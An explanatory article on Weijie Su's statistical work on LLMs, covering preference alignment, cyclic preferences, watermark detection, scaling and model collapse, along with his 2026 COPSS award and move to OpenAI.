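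The metric takes the reward model as the truth, so it cannot show whether the LLM came closer to real people's preferences. The tests also treat r/β as the reward, so they measure only the bias from the starting model. Another limit is that the metric compares the probabilities of exact wordings. A long answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its parts, so it is usually far smaller than a short one's, even if both recommend coffee. The starting model's preference within a pair was very often close to 0% or 100%, and Su and his coauthors suspect that differences in length are part of the reason. A more direct test would count how often each opinion appears in the answers. No AI company appears to have reported training a model with preference matching.

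### When a split is worth matching

Xiao and colleagues want a model to match people's preferences only where a question has no single correct answer. If 60% of people picked Canberra as the capital of Australia and 40% picked Sydney, a model that matched them would be wrong 40% of the time. The formula doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of question, so a developer would have to separate matters of taste from matters of fact before training. In *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (2023), Song, Cai, Lee and Su found that a reward model trained for too long on rankings ends up with the same spread of scores for every question, whether it has one right answer or many good ones. The scores may therefore not help a developer separate them.

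Even for matters of taste, matching can satisfy fewer users than always giving the most popular answer. If 60% of users want coffee, 40% want tea, and the LLM cannot tell who is asking, matching gives the right suggestion to 52% of them (0.6² + 0.4²), while always suggesting coffee would please 60%. But matching gives some tea drinkers what they want, and whether that justifies the lower average satisfaction is a question about fairness that the mathematics doesn't settle. If the LLM can ask the user or offer both drinks, it can avoid this trade-off.

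The case for matching is stronger when people use an LLM to learn what a population wants. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know whether customers split 90/10 or 20/80, and it can't learn this from a model that always names the same dish.

### Cycles that no score can represent

Preference matching still needs a reward model, and for some preferences no accurate one exists. For example, suppose one third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, which is called a Condorcet cycle. A reward model would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible.

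*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. It also proves that cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows, under a general model of random preferences called the Luce model. Su, Long, Xiao and two coauthors presented the paper at ICML 2026, and the *Annals of Statistics* has accepted it.

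For example, if three people each rank three answers at random, they produce a cycle with probability 1/18. 300 answers can be split into 100 separate trios, and the chance that none of these forms a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%. Real preferences are less random, and a cycle among three mediocre answers does little harm, so a reward model can be a good approximation even where a perfect fit is impossible.

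Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, doesn't use scores. It treats alignment as a game in which two players each choose an answer and people's preference between the two decides who wins. The LLM learns a Nash equilibrium, a way of playing that no opponent can beat on average. For the cycle above, this means giving each answer a third of the time. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* shows that the LLM keeps a mixture unless one answer wins a majority against every other, and that under the Luce model there is probably no such answer. Some variety can therefore survive without an extra term like −log π.

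However, varied answers do not necessarily match the proportions of people's preferences. With only coffee and tea and a 60/40 split, the winning strategy is to suggest coffee every time. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) shows that the same collapse can happen with more answers, even when the Bradley–Terry model holds. It also proves that no payoff learnable from comparisons can make the equilibrium match people's preferences. The game can therefore handle cyclic preferences but does not reproduce the proportions. Preference matching can reproduce them, but it needs a reward model.

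### A different complaint about RLHF

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, judge alignment methods by how satisfied users are on average. Comparisons between answers are a poor guide to average satisfaction because they don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to the other. Suppose six users out of ten get a benefit of 0.6 from answer A and 0.5 from answer B, while the other four get 0 from A and 1 from B. If everyone picks the answer they like better, A wins 60% to 40%. But the average benefit is 0.36 if the LLM always gives A, 0.50 if it gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, and 0.70 if it always gives B.

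No method can fully avoid this problem using only the comparisons. Gölz and colleagues therefore calculate each method's distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average benefit and the average benefit users get. Distortion depends on how sharply people's choices follow their preferences, written here as b (the paper's β, which is unrelated to the β in RLHF). Nash learning guarantees a distortion of about b/2, which is the best possible. RLHF's distortion is at least about b even without the penalty. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially in b or be unbounded, depending on which pairs of answers people compare.

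*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, which Haghtalab later coauthored with Oko, Ulichney and others, softens that verdict. It argues that RLHF does reasonably well on average benefit when training limits how extreme the reward scores can be. This does not answer Su's objection, because a method can do well on average and still give the minority nothing.

### Detecting a watermark

Like Su's work on privacy, the group's work on watermarks is based on hypothesis testing. A company that hides a statistical signal in its LLM's text can later test whether a passage came from that LLM. The test can wrongly flag a human's writing or miss text that the LLM wrote. Whoever runs the test normally has neither the user's question nor the probabilities the LLM gave to each word. In *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024), published in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2025,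 Li, Ruan and colleagues build the test on a "pivot", a number whose distribution for human text is known whatever the text is about.

Their main example is the Gumbel-max watermark, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson devised while working at OpenAI. LLMs write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, a secret key and the few tokens just before it generate a random-looking number U between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The LLM then picks the token with the largest value of

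U^(1/p)

where p is the probability it gives to that token. If "coffee" and "tea" both have p = 0.5 and their numbers are 0.9 and 0.6, the values are 0.81 and 0.36, so the LLM writes "coffee". Averaged over the possible numbers, each token still appears with its original probability p, so the watermark does not change the LLM's word frequencies.

Anyone with the key can recompute U for each token in a passage, which gives a number Y. A human writer does not know the key, so Y for human text is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and averages 1/2. When the LLM chose between two equally likely tokens, Y is the larger of two random numbers and averages 2/3. When the LLM was certain of the next token, there was no choice for the watermark to influence and Y contains no signal, so predictable text is hard to watermark.

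The detector turns each Y into a score, adds up the scores and compares the total with a threshold. Because the distribution of Y for human text is known, the detector can set the threshold to give any chosen false alarm rate. The best score is the one that misses the least machine text, and classical statistics could identify it if the LLM's probabilities were known. Li and colleagues assume only that no token has a probability above some limit, and choose the score whose miss rate falls fastest as the text gets longer, in the worst case that the limit allows.

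With a limit of one half, the worst case is two equally likely tokens, and the best score is log(2Y). A Y of 0.9 adds 0.59 to the total, while a Y of 0.1 subtracts 1.61, because low values are rare in watermarked text. Aaronson's score, −log(1 − Y), adds 2.30 and 0.11 for the same values, so high values raise the total sharply but low ones hardly count as evidence of a human writer.

### What editing does to the signal

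Editing a token makes its Y as random as in human text. Since each token's numbers depend on the few tokens before it, changing one word can also erase the signal in the next few. If a fraction ε of the tokens keep their signal, a detector that averages Y needs about 1/ε² times as much text to be equally reliable, or 25 times as much when a fifth of them keep it. After a complete rewrite, no test can detect the watermark because no signal remains.

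The watermark can survive a good deal of ordinary paraphrasing if the text is long enough. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) studied a different watermark in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* and could still detect it after people had heavily paraphrased the text. With a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, they needed 800 tokens on average, which is several hundred words and longer than many emails or short homework answers.

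*Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (2024), another paper from Su's group, offers a better test for edited text, called Tr-GoF. Instead of adding up scores, it compares the whole distribution of the Y values with the one expected from a human writer. A surplus of very high values can reveal the watermark even if the edits have brought the total score down to a normal level. Su and his coauthors prove that Tr-GoF is optimal for the Gumbel-max watermark in certain limiting cases with heavy editing and a weak signal, and that rules based on sums are not. The test can be used without knowing how much of the text someone has edited.

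Companies have reported using watermarks, but not these detection rules. According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI has implemented the Gumbel-max watermark internally. Google uses a different watermark, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini chatbot. SynthID-Text selects each token through a series of random knockout rounds, as its developers describe in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024).

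## 2025–2026: the case for a theory of AI, the COPSS award and OpenAI

In *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?*, an essay for other statisticians, Su (2025) argues that LLMs do need such foundations and that statisticians should start work now. The essay covers twelve research topics, including watermarking and preference alignment. It appeared in May 2025, and Su revised it in January 2026.

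Su uses "statistics" to mean the tradition of models whose parameters a person can interpret, with a measure of how uncertain each conclusion is. SLOPE, which controls the false discovery rate, belongs to this tradition, but a neural network that predicts well without anyone knowing why does not. In a broader sense, an LLM is already statistics, since it learns patterns from data and follows few handwritten rules.

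### Why an LLM might need statistics

Su's first argument starts from the fact that an LLM picks each token at random, according to a set of probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. A doctor who consults an LLM needs to know how much its answers vary and how often its confident answers are right.

Randomness can also be useful. Watermarks rely on it, and so does speculative sampling, which makes a large LLM write faster. A small, cheap model proposes the next token. If the large model gives that token probability P and the small one gives it probability Q, the large model accepts it with probability

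min(1, P/Q)

After a rejection, the large model draws a replacement from the tokens for which P is larger than Q, in proportion to the difference. Suppose the large model gives "coffee" 60% and "tea" 40%, while the small one gives them 80% and 20%. The small model proposes coffee 80% of the time and the large one accepts three quarters of those proposals, so coffee appears 60% of the time. The small model proposes tea the other 20% of the time, and the large one always accepts it. The rejected coffee proposals, 20% of the total, are all replaced with tea, which raises tea's share to 40%. The text therefore has exactly the large model's probabilities, although the small model supplied four out of five tokens. The method saves time because the large model can check several proposed tokens at once. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built a version of it into its V3 model.

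The second argument is that LLMs are black boxes and will stay that way. Su likens them to the systems biologists study. Physicists can often predict a system's behavior from known laws, but biologists usually have to infer what they can from observations because too many unknown parts interact. The largest LLMs have close to a trillion parameters, and Su cites a theorem by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke showing that networks with certain regularity properties need a vast number of parameters. LLMs also have no single correct design, since several architectures and training algorithms work well, and developers found these largely by trial and error.

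Some researchers try to trace the computations inside a network, but Su considers their results partial and says they take considerable resources to obtain. A statistician can study a model's inputs and outputs without examining its internals. For instance, a developer can train models on different mixes of web text, books and code, then use regression to estimate how the mix affects their abilities. Statisticians also know how measurements can mislead. Su compares tuning LLMs to popular benchmarks with p-hacking, in which a researcher tries one analysis after another until something looks significant.

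### Progress by engineering and scale

The obvious reply is that LLMs got this far without much of this kind of statistics. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton observed that lasting progress in AI had come from more computation and data, rather than from human knowledge or intricate design. Su himself says that theory has trailed practice since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. Scaling laws show how far developers can get without a theory. One common form predicts a model's average error on new text as

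L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate the other constants from experiments. If α were 1/3, for example, making the model eight times larger would halve the second term. A developer can plan an expensive training run with this formula without knowing why it holds.

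Su points out that Sutton wrote in his essay that "statistics and computation came to dominate the field". But he concedes that Sutton uses "statistics" broadly enough to include neural networks, so the quotation does not support the case for statistics in the narrower sense. In his better answer, Su accepts the history but draws a different conclusion from it. To get better results, developers keep changing their models before anyone has understood the previous ones, so the best models are always black boxes, which statistics is well suited to studying. The scaling law is itself a curve fitted to data, and it puzzles theorists because classical learning theory predicts that improvement levels off once a model is more complex than its data require.

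This is a good case that LLMs raise statistical problems, but a weaker one that their developers need statisticians. Researchers at Google and DeepMind devised speculative sampling, and AI companies produced the best-known scaling laws. Su warns that computer scientists, who often have solid training in statistics, may solve these problems first, and that their methods may then stay in use even if statisticians later find better ones. He therefore urges his colleagues not to wait for the field to settle, and adds that many of the topics need little computing power, often just paid access to an existing model.

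One example of what theory can offer is a 2024 theorem by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala on hallucination, the tendency of LLMs to make up facts. They proved that a model with well-calibrated probabilities must sometimes hallucinate, regardless of its architecture or how clean its data is. They used Alan Turing and I. J. Good's rule that the share of observations that occur only once estimates the chance that the next one will be new. If a fifth of the arbitrary facts in the training data occur only once, a calibrated model will invent such facts at a rate of roughly a fifth. Su finds the result insightful but the mathematical model behind it "highly stylized" compared with the hallucinations users encounter.

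He predicts a "mosaic" of separate methods, each built for a particular problem, and does not expect such results to add up to one grand theory.

### The COPSS award and promotion

COPSS announced Su's award on February 6, 2026, Beijing time, according to 科技日报 (*Science and Technology Daily*). The citation, which the Institute of Mathematical Statistics (IMS) also published, has five parts: the statistical foundations of generative AI, including the watermarking, alignment and ranking of LLMs; privacy and the census; peer review in machine learning; convex optimization; and deep learning theory together with high-dimensional inference. COPSS rules allow the committee to honor either a single extraordinary contribution or an outstanding body of work, and Su's citation describes a body of work.

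The award dates from 1976 and comes with a plaque and $2,000. Candidates must normally be under 41 throughout the year of the award. Tony Cai, also of Wharton's statistics department, won it in 2008. Su is the first ethnic Chinese winner since Samuel Kou of Harvard in 2012.

Su was still an associate professor when COPSS wrote its biography of him, but he was a full professor by June. He later told 甲子光年 that the promotion had come as a matter of course, and that the prize moved him more because it was recognition from his own field.

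He received the award on August 5 at the Joint Statistical Meetings in Boston. According to 网易, he said in his speech that statistics will keep growing as long as there are data, uncertainty and problems to solve, that AI will only amplify this, and that there has never been a better time to be a statistician.

### The move to OpenAI

By then Su had taken leave from Wharton to join OpenAI and work on model training. He announced the move on May 30 and has not disclosed his exact duties. It began with a video call in December 2025 from Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher whose theorem Su's essay cites, and four rounds of interviews followed. Many years earlier, while still an academic, Bubeck had noticed Su's work on optimization, the field of the Nesterov equation. Su's colleagues at OpenAI include Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and is also on academic leave.

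Su explained the decision to 胡 of the Chinese technology site Leiphone, in an interview that was online by June 11. He said that many of the basic questions he had long cared about were now appearing in the most advanced models, at full scale. His group at Penn had proposed ideas for AI algorithms but lacked the computing power and infrastructure to test them in large experiments.

That remark doesn't contradict the essay's claim that much research on LLMs is cheap, because the two concern different work. A statistician can test a watermark detector or measure an LLM's uncertainty from outside. But a new training algorithm may help a small model and fail on a large one, so testing it requires a large experiment. In the August interview with the magazine The Intellectual, which 网易 carried, Su cited a better training method that makes LLMs cheaper to build as an example of what applied mathematics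 should achieve.

He also thinks AI companies have more use for theorists than before. Their infrastructure is now mature and AI agents write much of the code, so good hypotheses and well-designed experiments are what companies lack. The leading models now perform similarly in ordinary conversation but differ in how reliably they handle hard tasks in complicated settings. Su expects progress on those tasks to depend on understanding how data are distributed and how far a test result can be trusted.

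Both 胡 and 甲子光年 state that the opinions in their interviews are Su's own, not OpenAI's. His remarks to The Intellectual are also his own views.

### Scaling and synthetic data

In the June interview, 胡 asked whether scaling laws have an absolute limit. Su had thought about this two years earlier and doubts that a complete answer exists, because "data" is not a single well-defined quantity. The D in the formula counts tokens, but two datasets with the same number of tokens can differ in how much information they contain, how well they cover rare cases and whether anyone can check the answers in them. A scaling law may therefore hold for one and fail for the other. For example, a developer who has estimated B and β from ordinary web pages cannot assume that they apply to text written by AI. People now produce data faster than ever with AI's help, and Su says only experiments can show whether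 the new data are rich enough to keep models improving.

He was more definite about model collapse, the degradation of models trained on other models' output. He considers collapse almost inevitable in theory if developers repeatedly reuse synthetic data without processing it. The models then form a closed system with no contact with the real world, and the range of the data keeps narrowing. He loosely compares this to rising entropy.

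Suppose a model estimates the mean and variance of a bell curve from 100 samples and generates 100 new ones, and each later model learns only from the previous model's samples. The curve tends to narrow because the standard maximum likelihood estimate of the variance is on average 1% too low. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. After 500 rounds it is below 1%, and the rare cases have disappeared. If half of each round's samples come from the original curve instead, the expected variance settles at about 99% of the original.

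Su therefore thinks synthetic data can still be useful if developers bring in outside information when they generate or filter the data. This information can come from human knowledge or feedback from the environment. For instance, a program that checks proofs can remove the false ones before the next model learns from them.

Su once wondered whether models would learn to reason better if they had to answer directly, without first writing out a chain of thought, because the training would be harder. He now thinks this was probably a mistake, because many complex questions have no clear-cut answer, and finding one that does exist often takes attempts that look wrong.

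### The alignment tax and the middle scale

The "alignment tax" is the loss of ability that a model can suffer when developers train it to be safe or to follow human preferences. Su told 胡 that the trade-off is real, since improving one measure tends to worsen another, but that developers can reduce it and that it does less damage as models become more capable. He gave no measurements, so this is a judgment about where the technology is going. His group's preference matching showed a similar trade-off, with less bias but modestly higher perplexity.

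Asked whether mathematics could work out exactly how much ability a model must lose for a given amount of alignment, Su compared the problem to physics, which does well with very small things, such as particles, and with the universe as a whole, but struggles with living systems in between. He sees the same pattern in LLMs. At the small end, theory can guide the design of optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters. His example is Muon, which treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and evens out each update so that a few strong directions do not dominate. (Su, Tim Lau and Qi Long had studied optimizers of this kind in 2025.) Scaling laws are at the large end. The middle is hardest, because data, model, tasks and human feedback all affect one another there.

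In August, Su told 沈 and colleagues that he hopes to design better algorithms in the short term and build a systematic mathematical theory of AI in the long term. Yap (2026), in *PKU Alumnus Su Weijie Wins Statistics' Top Honor, the COPSS Presidents' Award*, connects the long-term hope with his move to OpenAI. Such a theory would be much more ambitious than the mosaic in his essay, which he had revised only seven months earlier. In the essay, he calls neat, physics-like laws for LLMs highly improbable. A theory of optimizers and scaling laws might be consistent with both the essay and his long-term hope. But human feedback belongs to the middle scale, so that theory would leave out much of alignment, one of the subjects for which he won the COPSS award.

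### AI and the mathematicians

In June, Su described AI as far broader than any person but less deep than the best specialists. He thought academics had the opposite strengths, so the two would complement each other. He expected further progress in specialist fields to depend on close cooperation with universities.

In mathematics, the remark about depth was soon out of date. OpenAI had announced on May 20 that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. 甲子光年 lists what came next:

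| Date in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| July 19 | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found by Claude |
| August 1 | OpenAI published ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science by its Astra model |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra proved that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes are at most 186 apart |
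| September 4 | Claude completed the first full computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 11 days |
| September 8 | An internal OpenAI model showed that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time under a smooth outside force |

The Fermat result is a check of a theorem that people had already proved, so it demonstrates speed and care more than originality. The other results are new, and the Navier–Stokes one concerns one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, on which specialists had worked for decades. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, so these results do not show whether AI has caught up with specialists in fields where checking is slow or expensive.

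Su spoke with 甲子光年 on August 12, between the July and September results, and the outlet published the conversation on September 9. By then he saw the human advantage in mathematics as cultural, whereas his June remark had depended on AI being worse than experts at solving problems. He said that AI was on its way to becoming a "super problem-solver", but that mathematics is a culture thousands of years old, in which a community shares a sense of which problems are hard and which are worth solving. In his view, Riemann and Grothendieck mattered less for the problems they solved than for giving others a new way to see mathematics. He believes that this cultural work becomes more valuable as AI gets better at proofs.

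In the same interview, he said that 2026 felt to him similar to the Copernican revolution, when the sun replaced the Earth at the center of the universe. The outlet's explanation of the comparison is that people are now realizing they are not the only intelligent beings.

### AI safety

Su has said less in public about AI safety. When he won the award in February, he told 科技日报 that statistics was changing from a data analysis tool into a core theoretical basis for making AI trustworthy, interpretable and safe. His examples were measuring the uncertainty of LLMs, assessing bias and fairness, and protecting private data. The essay treats alignment similarly, putting privacy and fairness under the same heading as human feedback. It leaves open whether LLMs will lead to artificial general intelligence, though Su thinks they will very probably remain an important part of AI.

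In the August conversation with 甲子光年, Su also discussed self-improving AI and how a mathematical theory of LLMs might help solve safety problems. No public statement by Su on extinction risk, regulation or a pause in AI development has been found.
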